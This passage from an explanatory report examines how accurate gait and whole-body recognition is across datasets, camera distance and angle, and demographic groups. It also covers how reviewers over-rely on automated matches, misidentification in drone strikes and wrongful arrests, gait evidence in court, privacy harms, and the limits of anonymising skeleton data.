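| GaitGraph2 | Skeleton | 18.6% | 0.8% | 71.8% | 6.5% |
| GaitTR | Skeleton | 30.8% | 0.6% | 90.2% | 4.4% |
| GPGait | Normalised skeleton | 47.5% | 4.2% | 81.0% | 31.0% |
| SkeletonGait | Drawn skeleton | 50.1% | 12.3% | 77.7% | 49.9% |
| MHRGait | Rig controls | 67.8% | 13.7% | 87.5% | 68.7% |
| DeepGaitV2 | Silhouettes | 82.3% | 38.4% | 87.6% | 64.0% |
| MHRGait++ | Silhouettes and rig controls | 90.6% | 66.5% | 94.6% | 76.9% |

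On SUSTech1K, GaitGraph2 keeps about 4% of its original accuracy, MHRGait 20%, DeepGaitV2 47% and MHRGait++ 73%. MHRGait is slightly better than silhouettes on the laboratory set but much worse on SUSTech1K, so the claim that pose transfers well between collections is only partly true. This is probably because pose estimation works more consistently in a laboratory than at night or when people carry umbrellas.

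Models that use colour video also transfer fairly well to new datasets. BigGait scores 56.4% on SUSTech1K after training on CCPG, and Gait-X, which adds colour to silhouettes, scores 73.4%, more than MHRGait++. But both do badly on CASIA-B* when people change clothes. BigGait falls from 77.4% in normal walking to 33.6%, and Gait-X from 81.8% to 28.5%.

One reason for these losses is that networks learn characteristics of the image collection as well as of the people in it. In *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification*, Metz, Hill and colleagues (2025) examined four networks trained on 1.9 million images from nine databases. The signatures revealed the person's sex, the direction from which the camera saw them, and even which database the image came from. When signatures reflect the camera as well as the person, two strangers at the same site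 can have more similar signatures than one man at two sites.

The size of the training set also matters. CCPG provides only 100 people for training, while FarSight trained on 3,194. A system with more varied training would probably lose less accuracy, so the table is not a forecast for BRIAR.

The BRIAR results may still be too optimistic for the same reason. According to *Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset*, the testing team assigned some volunteers from each collection to training and others to testing. FarSight was therefore tested on new people, but at sites and on cameras much like those in its training footage. According to *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, its training data also included videos that five research teams filmed at their own locations, which adds some variety. A test at a site that contributed nothing to training would be more informative.

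### Errors from the pose estimator

The pose estimates that a recogniser depends on can be quite accurate under favourable conditions. *Can a single ordinary video camera measure how you walk*, a research summary from the Canadian MSK Rehab Research Network, describes a study in which four cameras filmed 46 healthy adults walking on a treadmill while wearing motion sensors. With the best-placed camera, the software estimated body positions to within about 3 centimetres and joint angles to within about 4 degrees, a seventh of the 28-degree knee bend in the earlier example.

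A distant camera makes this much harder. Lin and colleagues put typical pose errors at two to four pixels, which would be 9 to 17 centimetres on a 1.7-metre man who is only 40 pixels tall in the image, like the watchtower figure.

Errors also depend on what people wear. In the treadmill study, estimates were more accurate when people wore tight clothes or clothes that stood out from the background. The study did not control clothing, so this finding is tentative, but it is plausible because a long coat hides the knees and the software has to estimate where they are.

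The software in that study also smoothed out some of the natural variation in how people move. This could hide early signs of a walking problem from a clinic, and it could remove the quirks, such as a slight limp, that help a recogniser tell people apart.

A recogniser can also learn a pose estimator's consistent errors as though they were part of a person's walk. If the estimator always puts the knees too high under a particular kind of coat, a recogniser that learned this error would score well as long as the same people wore the same coats, and fail when they changed coats. A different estimator or a new camera would also change the errors. This may be part of why skeleton systems transfer so badly.

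### Height, distance and weather

Drones film people from angles that are rare in ordinary training footage. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* compiles results from DroneGait, a collection of 96 people filmed at vertical angles from 0 to 80 degrees. The system AGG-Net ranks the right person first 92.3% of the time when both videos come from the ground, and 69.6% when both come from the air. When one comes from the air and the other from the ground, accuracy is 54.4% or 48.9%, depending on which video is being identified. A military user comparing drone footage with a checkpoint recording is more likely to face this mixed case.

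Recognition is hardest when the camera looks down at a steep angle. CVVNet, another system, scores 88.9% in normal walking at angles of 30 to 60 degrees, but 34.3% at 60 to 80 degrees. At 70 degrees, a person appears about a third of their normal height, and their head and shoulders hide much of their legs. V-Distill, a third system, scores 81.0% in normal walking at these steep angles, though a gap this large may partly reflect differences in how the two systems' developers ran the tests. V-Distill's score falls to 48.1% after a change of clothes.

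Distance matters even when the camera is level. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which helped to test the BRIAR systems, analysed their scores in *From Data to Insights* (2024). The analysis covered drones, raised cameras and distances up to 1,000 metres, and used a linear model to estimate how much each condition contributed to a score while allowing for the others. Resolution and camera distance were the best predictors of accuracy, ahead of temperature, wind, sunlight and turbulence.

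Turbulence may still impair recognition. It builds up over distance, so some of its effect can appear in a model as an effect of distance. The same is true of camera shake, which *Whole-body Detection, Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range* (2023) reports is common in BRIAR's outdoor videos and increases significantly with range. A longer lens could reduce the loss from low resolution, but it would also magnify the shake and the turbulence.

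IARPA's call for proposals had ruled out snow, but *Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset* describes a collection in a Chicago suburb in January 2023 that ended in significant snow. The cold and snow damaged several sensors. An earlier collection took place in Tennessee in late summer. This variety of weather makes the results more credible, though the two collections provide little evidence about desert haze or monsoon rain. The aerial survey lists cloud, fog, haze and rain among the main difficulties of filming from the air.

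Obstacles are also difficult to test realistically. In SUSTech1K, the silhouette recogniser scores 88.5% on partly hidden walkers and 87.4% on normal walking, so the obstruction in that collection must be mild. A man hidden below the waist by a wall would be much harder to recognise, because neither silhouettes nor pose estimates would contain direct evidence about his legs.

### Loads, shoes and the passage of time

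Carrying a load changes a person's outline and often their movement. On CASIA-B*, a bag lowers the silhouette recogniser's accuracy by about four points and MHRGait's by about thirteen. An arm that holds a strap no longer swings, and MHRGait gives a lot of weight to arms and hands. BRIAR's volunteers walked around wearing a weighted backpack, but the published description does not give separate accuracy figures for that activity.

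The effects of shoes and time are harder to judge from recent scores, because the four benchmarks do not report them separately. The HumanID challenge of 2005 did, and its simple algorithm was less accurate after a six-month gap than after a change of shoes.

BRIAR's tests probably provide little evidence about how well recognition works as time passes. Each volunteer took part for up to four hours in total, so the gallery and probe recordings appear to come from the same visit. Even in a second set of clothes, a volunteer still has the same weight, haircut and any sore ankle. The lorry driver may have gained ten kilograms or recovered from an operation by the time he is seen from the watchtower.

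People can also deliberately change their clothing, their movement or the footage itself to avoid a match or to cause a false one.

### Error rates for different groups of people

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* summarises how both kinds of face recognition error vary by age, sex and race for each algorithm in its one-to-one test. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent for gait or whole-body recognition, so the evidence that follows is indirect.

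Sex and body size are the best documented of the traits a signature depends on. Pal and colleagues found that signatures encode body mass index and sex. A network can use a trait and still be equally accurate for everyone, so this does not show that error rates differ, but it does suggest that people will be confused with others of the same sex and similar build. If a watch list contains only men, and women almost never match anyone on it, then an overall false positive rate of 1% in a crowd that is half women means a rate of about 2% for the men. The rate would presumably be higher still for men built like someone on the list.

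Errors can also arise earlier, when the system estimates pose. In the treadmill study, pose estimates were somewhat less accurate for taller and heavier people. The study included only healthy young adults, so it provides no evidence about children or older people. Duan and colleagues leave demographic bias caused by pose errors to future work.

There is very little evidence on whether skin colour affects recognition. Silhouettes and joint positions don't record skin colour, but the software that extracts them works from ordinary video and may be less accurate where a person contrasts poorly with the background. The networks that Metz and colleagues studied also used the face to some extent without being trained to, so differences in how well networks handle faces of different skin colours could carry over into body recognition. The BRIAR data can't settle the question, because volunteers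 in the third and fourth collections overwhelmingly described themselves as white.

Dress varies by culture and religion as well as by season. A long robe or a full skirt hides the knees and widens the outline, which affects both pose and silhouette. If a woman always wears such clothes, her gallery recording would have the same problem, and the system might have little to distinguish her from other women dressed the same way. The published description of BRIAR's volunteers does not indicate that long robes were common among them.

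Disability could make a person easier or harder to identify. Someone with an unusual gait may be easier to pick out, which is a disadvantage if they want to go unnoticed. But if their condition varies from day to day, the system may recognize them on bad days and miss them on good ones. A prosthetic leg or crutches could also cause errors in a pose estimator designed to detect two ordinary legs. Someone in a wheelchair has no gait cycle, so a whole-body system would have to identify them from the face and upper body.

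## From a false match to a person harmed

A false match harms someone only when people act on it. A similarity score usually passes through several people before it leads to a missile strike or an arrest, and each of them has a chance to catch the mistake.

### Kinds of misidentification

A misidentification is a decision that gives a person a name, a history or a status that is not theirs. The simplest kind is a wrong name, as when the software matches the shepherd to the lorry driver's gallery entry. The false positive identification rate measures how often such errors occur.

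A wrong link joins sightings of two different people. Suppose a drone follows Person 17 away from a weapons store, loses him behind a barn and mistakes a shepherd on the other side for him. The record then shows the shepherd leaving the weapons store. The false positive identification rate does not include this error, because it involves no gallery or name. If a checkpoint camera later films the shepherd showing his pass, the visit to the store is recorded under his correct name.

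Analysts may also wrongly believe that the lorry driver is carrying explosives, even when the software has identified him correctly. Better recognition cannot correct that belief, and it makes the driver easier to find. Such beliefs sometimes come from informants with their own motives. MERIP's *Victims of Circumstance* (2002) reported Afghan claims that local factions had passed intelligence to US forces partly to settle scores.

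People may still disagree about who was killed long after a strike. In September 2010, a US air strike in Afghanistan killed a group of men whom the researcher Kate Clark identified as parliamentary campaigners. She had interviewed survivors, police, Afghan officials and officers of the unit responsible, according to emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011). The US special operations command still maintained that it had killed a senior Taliban official.

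### What reviewers do with a match

In a typical system, the software raises an alert or returns a shortlist, and a reviewer compares the footage with the gallery recordings. If the reviewer confirms a match, a commander or detective decides what to do. By then, they may have a plain statement that the lorry driver is at the crossing instead of a score.

The reviewer has a hard job because true alerts are rare. In the watchtower example, only 3 of the 103 alerts were correct. A reviewer who confirmed all three, and wrongly confirmed one in ten of the rest, would forward 13 names, 10 of them wrong. For half the names to be right, the reviewer would have to reject 97 of the 100 false alerts.

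No comparable experiment on gait reviewers has turned up, but psychologists have tested people who review face matches. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, had software search more than a million Australian passport photographs and return the eight most similar to each applicant. Half the lists contained an older picture of the applicant. Students had to pick it out or say it was missing, and they were right 45% of the time for adults and 39% for children. Passport officers who used the software at work did no better. Seven specialist examiners beat both groups by 20 percentage points, so reviewers can be more accurate, but experience alone does not make them so. The photographs were up to ten years apart, which made the task harder, but they were far clearer than any picture of a forty-pixel figure.

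Other information about a candidate can influence a reviewer as much as the picture does. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 members of the public a surveillance picture of a robber and three candidates, all of them presumably innocent lookalikes. Each candidate had a made-up similarity score or a made-up background. In one version of the task 74% of participants accused one of the three, and in another 57% did. A high score made a face seem more like the robber's but did not change whom people accused. A criminal record did, and 51% of those who accused somebody chose the man with the record, compared with the third expected by chance.

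The participants had no training, and most did badly on an attention check. The result still matters for watch lists, because there is a reason to suspect everyone on them.

Reviewers also defer to the software when it is wrong. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, then showed them the verdict of a system that was right 92.3% of the time and let them change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 79%, still well below the system's own, but it fell on the pairs the system got wrong. People who had been guessing, as reviewers of distant gait footage often will be, switched to the system's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had been definite.

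In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) found the same weakness across five experiments. Even when the system erred only on pairs that people usually find easy, participants often failed to correct the errors, and they overruled many of its correct decisions.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether faces were real or computer-generated, and gave them advice that was right half the time. Participants followed advice labelled as AI no more than advice labelled as human, and they followed correct advice more often than incorrect advice. But the study used faces that most people can classify unaided, so participants could check the advice themselves.

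One remedy is to have reviewers judge the footage before they see the software's answer. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes earlier work in which combining one face examiner's independent judgement with an algorithm's gave perfect accuracy. The method works only if the reviewer's judgement adds something to the software's, and the point-light experiments make that doubtful for gait.

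### Reviewers in uniform

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission in which 135 people had to remember whether a briefly shown aerial picture had carried an enemy or a civilian symbol. A humanoid robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. They also reversed their decision on whether to fire in 62% of those cases. When the robot agreed, their confidence rose by an average of 16%.

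Holbrook and colleagues did not try to imitate real targeting, and a talking robot may be more persuasive than text on a screen. Participants also showed some judgement, as they were less likely to give up a correct answer than an incorrect one, and less likely to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

Military training may help people resist wrong advice from an AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, then offered them advice from an AI or a human analyst. On the easier trials with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for young members of the public. When Kahn and colleagues counted only cases of wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates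 were 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. But cadets could check each aircraft against a guide, and a reviewer has no such guide to a stranger's walk.

Cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice, which both groups turned down in about 45% of trials. Rejecting correct advice can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 even though its combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner. Kahn and colleagues attribute the mistake to the crew rejecting the system's output under extreme stress.

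### The tall man at Zhawar Kili

On 4 February 2002 a CIA Predator drone fired a missile at a group of men near Zhawar Kili, a cave complex in eastern Afghanistan. The CIA had been watching the area for several hours. A source told The Washington Times (2002) that the drone had captured a fairly close-up image of a man in Arab dress, but "not good enough to detect facial stuff". Officials said he was taller than the men around him and that the others' behaviour suggested he was a leader. This led to speculation that the missile had killed Osama bin Laden. A Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn gave bin Laden's height as 193 to 198 centimetres.

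Four days later, the Pentagon's spokeswoman said that bad weather had kept US forces from the site and that officials did not know whom the strike had killed, according to *U.S. Following Up on Predator Strike; More Detainees Headed for GITMO* (2002). Journalists who went there and spoke to local leaders and the families of the dead named three men from nearby villages, Daraz Khan, Jehangir Khan and Mir Ahmed. Militants had deserted the place months earlier, according to Dialogic's *A Brief History of Drones* (2012), a repost of an article by John Sifton. The men had been collecting scrap metal, according to a Washington Post investigation reported in Dawn's *US missile killed peasant, says report* (2002). Some US officials still believed that the strike had killed an al-Qaeda finance chief, according to Dawn's *Top Al Qaeda man killed, says report* (2002).

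Most accounts identify Daraz Khan as the tall man. Matthew Nasuti, a former US Air Force captain, gives Khan's height as 180 centimetres, at least 13 less than bin Laden's. If bin Laden were 40 pixels tall in an image, Khan would be about 37. The observers were probably judging Khan's height against his two companions', which could show only that he was the tallest of the three. Arab dress, a respectful manner and a former militant camp were persuasive together, but none of them could distinguish bin Laden from a tall villager. The process also had no step at which an observer would have concluded that the man was nobody they knew.

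### The walking man at Abbottabad

Nine years later, US intelligence was again trying to identify a tall figure without seeing his face. Analysts had traced a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where a man walked around the grounds for an hour or two each day. They called him the Pacer, and could only narrow his height to between 5 feet 8 inches and 6 feet 8 inches (173 to 203 centimetres), according to Newser's *Osama bin Laden Takedown in Abbottabad Compound*, which summarises reporting by Bob Woodward.

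That range excludes short men and almost nobody else. From directly overhead, only a standing man's head and shoulders are visible, so an analyst has to infer his height from something else, such as his shadow. With the sun at 45 degrees, a shadow on flat ground is as long as the man is tall, so an error of 15 centimetres in locating its end produces the same error in his height. An error that size in either direction would produce a range as wide as the one reported.

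The National Intelligence Program (2012), a classified US budget summary that later leaked, records that analysts collected a significant amount of imagery and built 3D models after finding the compound. None of this established who the man was. His walk did suggest that he might be hiding, because he circled the yard every day and never left. One adviser put the chance that he was bin Laden at 40%.

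Would whole-body recognition have helped? Suppose, generously, that FarSight's one-to-one results for unusable faces applied to a view from above. It accepts 65% of genuine pairs and 0.1% of false ones. Bayes' rule gives

odds after a match = odds before × (true accept rate / false accept rate)

A 40% chance is odds of 0.67. A match multiplies those odds by 650, to 433, which is a probability of 99.8%. If the software found no match, the probability would fall only to 19%, because it rejects 35% of genuine pairs.

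The 99.8% is too high because the false accept rate comes from pairs of different people in the test, whereas analysts singled out the Pacer partly because he resembled bin Laden. If the software wrongly accepted one in ten men chosen that way (an invented figure), a match would raise the probability that the Pacer was bin Laden to only 81%. The same problem would have affected a check on Daraz Khan.

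The two cases differ most in how far the US relied on height. At Abbottabad, phone intercepts and the courier had provided the main lead, and the US sent soldiers who could look at the man before deciding who he was. CBS News' *Navy SEALs forgot to bring a tape measure* recounts that they had to improvise one to check the body's height. Raids can also go wrong. WEKU's *Afghan Raids Common, But What If Target Is Wrong?* (2011) reported that US forces carried out dozens of night operations a day in Afghanistan, most of them without a shot fired, and that Afghan politicians regularly complained that some caught the wrong man.

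### Whether better identification spares civilians

Supporters of recognition software can point to Zhawar Kili as the kind of death it might prevent. Holbrook and colleagues state the basic claim, that AI recommendations may save lives where AI outperforms humans. The full argument needs five premises:

1. Armed forces will attack particular people whether or not they have the software.
2. Some civilians die because the attackers mistake them for those people.
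3. The software distinguishes the intended target from others more reliably than the attackers can now.
4. The attackers hold fire when the software does not confirm the target.
5. Having the software does not lead to more attacks, or to attacks on weaker grounds.

If all five are true, fewer civilians die. The first is realistic for the US, which has attacked individuals from the air for more than two decades. The second is true, though nobody knows how many deaths it covers. Holbrook and colleagues cite official figures of hundreds of civilians killed in US drone attacks and independent estimates in the low thousands, but both include deaths from causes other than mistaken identity. The third is plausible when the alternative is judging a man by his height and clothes.

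The fourth premise is less secure. If the software missed true matches as often as FarSight does, a rule against firing without a match would stop about a third of attacks on the right person. Commanders who knew this would be tempted to overrule the software, and if they did, a non-match would no longer protect anyone.

A correct match protects people whom the attackers would otherwise have mistaken for the target, but not those standing beside him. If Daraz Khan had been bin Laden, the missile would still have killed his two companions. False matches also disproportionately affect the target's relatives and neighbours.

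The most serious objection is to the fifth premise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commander orders an attack only when he is 90% sure of a suspect's identity, and reaches that level for two suspects a year. On average, he attacks 0.2 wrong people a year. New software then makes him 95% sure about ten suspects a year. If he attacks them all, the average rises to 0.5, so more of the wrong people die even though each attack is half as likely to hit the wrong person.

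Software has already reduced the number of people needed for targeting. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data to find targets, used twenty people to match the output of an Iraq War cell that had needed more than two thousand. Maven is not a gait system, but a gait system would save labor in a similar way. The experiment with the robot also supports the objection, since meaningless agreement made people more confident.

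A defender of the argument can reply that commanders choose how much certainty to require. Kahn and colleagues make a related point about Lavender, an Israeli system that recommends targets in Gaza. They think early reports that its operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. If so, a commander who gets better software could demand more certainty and count any extra attacks as a drawback of the software. The argument is therefore strongest when software can only cancel an attack already planned on one person, and weakest when it picks targets out of a crowd.

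### Wrongful arrests

Police use of face recognition is the nearest documented parallel, and it shows how one false match can look like several pieces of evidence. In August 2024, Florida police arrested Robert Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), a sheriff's employee had run grainy surveillance images through a face recognition program, which returned Dillon as a possible match. Police put his photograph in a line-up, a restaurant employee picked it out, and a court issued a warrant.

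The employee's choice seemed to confirm the match, but it was not independent of it. When the software is wrong, it tends to return someone who looks like the suspect, so a witness who sees that person among random faces will tend to choose him too. A watchtower reviewer who compares a distant figure with the software's best match has the same problem.

The ACLU, the civil liberties group representing Dillon in his lawsuit, argues that police withheld evidence from the court suggesting he was not the suspect. An employee had called the suspect a regular customer, and a search of licence-plate reader data had not found Dillon's car nearby. Prosecutors dropped the charges, but he had spent a night in jail, pledged the title to his truck to post bond and lost income.

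The ACLU counts 15 known cases like his in the United States. OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) reports that an earlier Washington Post investigation found at least eight in which police relied on the software without checking alibis or other evidence. The true number is probably higher, because defendants often do not learn about the search. The AI Incident Database records that Miami police ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, leading to at least 186 arrests, and that fewer than 7% of defendants were told. Fifteen cases among many thousands of searches do not give an error rate, but they show that reviewers, witnesses and judges can all miss the same mistake.

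On 8 November 2025, Blaze News' *Former Capitol Police officer a forensic match for Jan. 6 pipe bomber* (2025) reported that a computer program had found a 94% match between a woman's walk and that of the person who planted two bombs in Washington in January 2021. According to Washington Examiner's *Ex-Capitol Police officer sues Blaze* (2026), the story led the FBI to investigate her, and Blaze News later retracted it. The Bulwark's *Lawsuit* reports that her suit describes agents in tactical gear, bomb-sniffing dogs and a helicopter at her home. On 4 December the FBI announced that the bomber was a man.

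The suit alleges that the reporter made the story up, according to Law & Crime, so the case is weak evidence of how accurate gait software is. It does show how persuasive a percentage can be. Even a genuine score of 94% would not mean a 94% chance that she was the bomber. Its value as evidence would depend on how many other people's walks scored as high against the same footage.

### Gait evidence in court

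Courts have mostly dealt with gait evidence from human experts, often podiatrists, who compare two recordings by eye. In an English case that EBR Attridge (2019) describes, a podiatrist testified to similarities between two walks as part of a circumstantial case before a jury. The Court of Appeal held that the judge was entitled to admit the evidence but declined to endorse podiatric evidence in general, so each English case depends on its own facts.

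Judges have since received some guidance. In November 2017 the Royal Society and the Royal Society of Edinburgh published a primer on gait analysis, one of the first two in a series for courts (Royal Society, *Courtroom science primers launched today*, 2017). *Forensic gait analysis* (Cubie, Theologis and colleagues, 2017) drew attention to the method's thin scientific basis. According to the Law Gazette, it found that courts rarely admitted such evidence but would probably see more of it as CCTV spread. England's Forensic Science Regulator followed with professional standards, now in their second edition (*Code of Practice for Forensic Gait Analysis*, 2020).

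Freckelton, in *Guarding the Gait*, reviews how courts in Canada, the UK and Australia have handled objections to gait evidence, and describes the discipline as in its infancy. The American Bar Association has cautioned against identifying a suspect by gait analysis alone, according to SAN's *Conservative publication identified a suspect in Jan. 6 pipe bomb case*.

Software has an advantage over a podiatrist here because testers can measure how often it is wrong. But to challenge a match, a defendant would need the error rate for footage as poor as the clip in evidence and for people of his build, and a benchmark average doesn't give him either.

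## What privacy means when a walk can identify someone

Daraz Khan and Robert Dillon suffered because other people took them for someone else. Recognition software that never made a mistake would prevent such cases, but its operators would still know where everyone on camera had been. The usual word for what people lose is privacy, which covers at least four separate interests. The shepherd who walks past the watchtower every day may want:

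- to stay nameless, so that strangers can see him without learning who he is
- to move about without anyone piecing his journeys together, even under a label such as Person 17
- to keep facts about his body, such as an illness, from people he has not told
- to attend a meeting or a protest without the authorities learning that he was there

Software can damage one of these and leave the others alone. Re-identification, for instance, can follow the shepherd for weeks without naming him.

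Gait bears on all four, and he can do little about it. A camera can record his walk from hundreds of metres away, so he has no reason to notice. He can leave his phone at home and cover his face, but neither hides his walk. He could disguise it, but he would have to do so wherever there might be a camera.

### What a walk reveals about health

Neurologists rate a patient's walk as part of the standard examination for Parkinson's disease, looking at stride length, speed and arm swing. Software can measure the same things from ordinary video, according to the review *AI Video Analysis in Parkinson's Disease*.

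Chu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *A deep learning-based silhouette gait detection framework for fall risk classification*, filmed 29 patients and 11 healthy people of similar age with smartphones. They reduced the side-on videos to silhouettes, trained a network on two-second clips, and diagnosed each person by a vote across their clips. The network was right for 95.7% of people it had not trained on, compared with 72.5% if it had called all 40 people patients. The test was fairly easy, because the patients had been ill for seven years on average and were off their medication, which makes symptoms more visible.

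The network detected 96.6% of patients with Parkinson's and wrongly flagged 7.8% of healthy people. Its results would be much less reliable for passers-by. If one passer-by in a hundred had Parkinson's, only about one in nine of those flagged would have the disease. The people wrongly flagged could still suffer if an employer or insurer believed the result.

Chu and colleagues chose silhouettes partly because they hide identifying details such as clothing. But DeepGaitV2 identifies people from silhouettes, so a single archive could be used both to identify someone and to guess at their health.

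A person's walk can also hint at future illness. *Gait and cognition in older adults* describes a study that followed 422 people in the Bronx over 21 years. They were aged 75 to 85 and free of dementia at the start. Dementia developed in 43% of those whose walk showed a neurological abnormality and in 26% of the rest. After statistical adjustment, people with an abnormal walk developed dementia at about twice the rate of the others (a hazard ratio of 2.03). An abnormal walk did not significantly predict Alzheimer's disease, the most common form of dementia.

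Changes in a person's gait over time may be more informative than a single recording. In *Increased temporal gait variability over time is related to future dementia*, Tian, Resnick and colleagues (2023) found that step timing became irregular faster in 24 people who later developed dementia than in 387 who stayed well. They used laboratory motion capture, and a surveillance camera recording 30 frames a second may not capture such small differences. But a camera network that links sightings of one person would collect, as a by-product, the repeated recordings a doctor needs to see the change.

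### The argument from linked sightings

The main privacy argument against gait recognition does not depend on names or diagnoses. It has three premises:

1. A walk can link sightings of one person on different cameras.
2. Linked sightings reveal a life, including where the person sleeps, works and worships, and whom they meet.
3. This exposure harms the person even if nobody misuses the record.

In *BFId*, a paper on identifying people from Wi-Fi signals, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) compare linking separate observations of one person to recognising the same stranger on the bus to work every day. They count this as breaking the stranger's anonymity, because anyone who can recognise him can usually find out his name later.

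Sceptics reply that the systems are too inaccurate for linking recordings to matter. Suppose a woman passes a camera and an operator wants to know where else she went. When faces are unusable, FarSight matches 65% of pairs of recordings that show the same person and 0.1% of pairs that show different people. If the operator compares her clip with 20,000 others from that day, ten of which show her, the software returns six or seven clips of her and about 20 of strangers, so only about a quarter of the matches are right.

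The operator can do much better by limiting the search by time and place. Perhaps 200 people passed the nearest cameras in the next ten minutes, and she was one of them. Among them, the software finds her 65% of the time and returns 0.2 strangers on average, so about three-quarters of matches are right. Weak software is more useful for following someone from camera to camera than for naming someone in a crowd.

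Within one day, her clothes would probably identify her as well as her walk would. Gait matters the next morning, when she has changed clothes, but by then the operator can no longer narrow the search to ten minutes. If each link has a 77% chance of being right, all five links in a chain will be right only about a quarter of the time, and the record might combine her movements with a stranger's. The objection is therefore correct that current software could not reliably reconstruct a month of her life from her walk alone.

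But it assumes that only current software will ever analyse her footage. FarSight's shortlists improved greatly between 2023 and 2025. Later software can be run on archived footage too, so how long the operator keeps the footage matters as much as how good the software is today.

The objection that what people do in public is not private holds for single sightings, but not for a record of someone's movements over time. A neighbour who recognises the shepherd's walk across a field has done nothing wrong. But no neighbour sees him leave home, visit a clinic, meet a cousin and return, day after day. Each event is public, but previously almost nobody could see the whole sequence. That sequence may also reveal his name. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed, with phone records of 1.5 million people, that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them.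 An operator who knows where the shepherd was on four occasions, for instance from a shop receipt or a clinic appointment, could probably work out which track is his.

Following one man day and night takes a team of officers, so police have had to choose whom to follow and presumably had a reason. That limit protected people's privacy. Camera software removes it by following everyone who passes, and it can also use old footage to trace where someone went before police took an interest in him, which a detective can't do by following him. Defenders of the software argue that it only does more cheaply what police have always been able to do. That comparison does support using it on a particular suspect whom officers could lawfully have followed, but not on everyone. Some courts have drawn this distinction in cases about tracking.

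The premise that exposure is harmful in itself is the hardest to defend. Many people would feel wronged if a stranger read their diary and never mentioned it, which suggests that harm does not require misuse. A critic can reply that an unread archive has harmed nobody yet and is only a risk. Even if that is right, archives leak, and governments and their purposes change, so a record of everybody's movements is a standing danger. That danger justifies limits on linking and storing such records, though probably not a ban on every use.

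### Unreliable and too powerful

The results for FarSight show how the technology can both make too many mistakes and give the authorities too much power. Critics often make both complaints, and their opponents reply that both can hardly be true.

Suppose police have gait recordings of 883 local activists and want to identify a masked woman who broke a window during a march. If she is on file, and if the test results carry over, one clip of her walking is enough to put her name among the 20 best matches in about nine searches out of ten, even though the police never saw her face. If she is not on file, the software still returns 20 names, all of people who did not break the window, so a search that is powerful against people on file can be unreliable about who did it.

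Live alerts work much less well, as the watchtower example showed, but detectives searching stored footage don't need them. They can try several clips of the same person, spend a week on the search, and check the resulting names against other records. Their results would probably be worse than FarSight's, because police would rarely have as many recordings of each person as FarSight's test galleries did.

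The reply succeeds against anyone who claims both that the software never works and that it tracks everybody perfectly. Better software would partly answer the complaint about mistakes but strengthen the complaint about power.

### Storing skeletons instead of video

One proposed safeguard is to delete the video and store only the skeletons extracted from it. These stick figures show no face, clothes or skin colour, and a human viewer can rarely tell who they are.

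Moon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition*, tested whether software can identify people from the movements of their joints. Depth cameras recorded 25 joints in 3D while volunteers performed everyday actions. Neural networks picked the right person out of 40 in 80% of tests, compared with 2.5% for guessing, even though the camera angles were not in the training data. On another dataset, networks correctly classified the sex of 87% of samples from people who were not in the training data.

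These were good recordings of a few people. Skeletons from distant video reveal less, as MHRGait's score of 10.9% on the varied CCGR-MINI collection suggests. But any safeguard that depends on poor cameras will weaken as cameras improve.

Deleting the most revealing part of a skeleton is not enough to hide a person's identity. Hanisch, Muschter and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Person Identification Through Gait*, removed or distorted one feature of motion-capture data at a time and retrained the recogniser after each change. They concluded that the data are highly redundant, so the remaining features can make up for a missing one. They also state that turning people in surveillance footage into point-light figures cannot protect their identities.

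Moon and colleagues instead trained a network, the anonymiser, to shift the joints slightly so that other software can still recognise the action but not the person. Its training minimises

A − α × H + β × D

A is the error of a network that recognises actions, H is the uncertainty of a network that tries to recognise the person, and D is the squared distance between the original joints and the shifted ones. The constants α and β set the weights of H and D. The anonymiser is designed to make the second network uncertain rather than wrong, because if that network always got a person's sex wrong, an attacker could reverse its answer.

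Methods for disguising motion data can look safer than they are. *A False Sense of Privacy* (2023) describes tests on motion-capture data from 57 people, disguised by adding noise, by keeping only the legs or the head, or by keeping only the changes between frames. Recognisers trained on undisguised data did no better than chance on any of the disguised versions, but those trained on disguised data did better, except where the noise was heavy.

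*MIRAGE* (Carr, Che and colleagues, 2026) applied this stricter test to several anonymisers, using the same collection of 40 people. The results below are for one type of network. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

| Skeletons | People identified by a recogniser trained on original skeletons | People identified by a recogniser retrained on altered skeletons | Actions recognised after retraining |
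|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.4% | not applicable | 89.1% |
| Moon and colleagues' method | 44.3% | 69.4% | 88.7% |
| MIRAGE | 10.4% | 43.4% | 83.9% |
| Motion transferred to another body | 22.1% | 12.2% | 55.4% |

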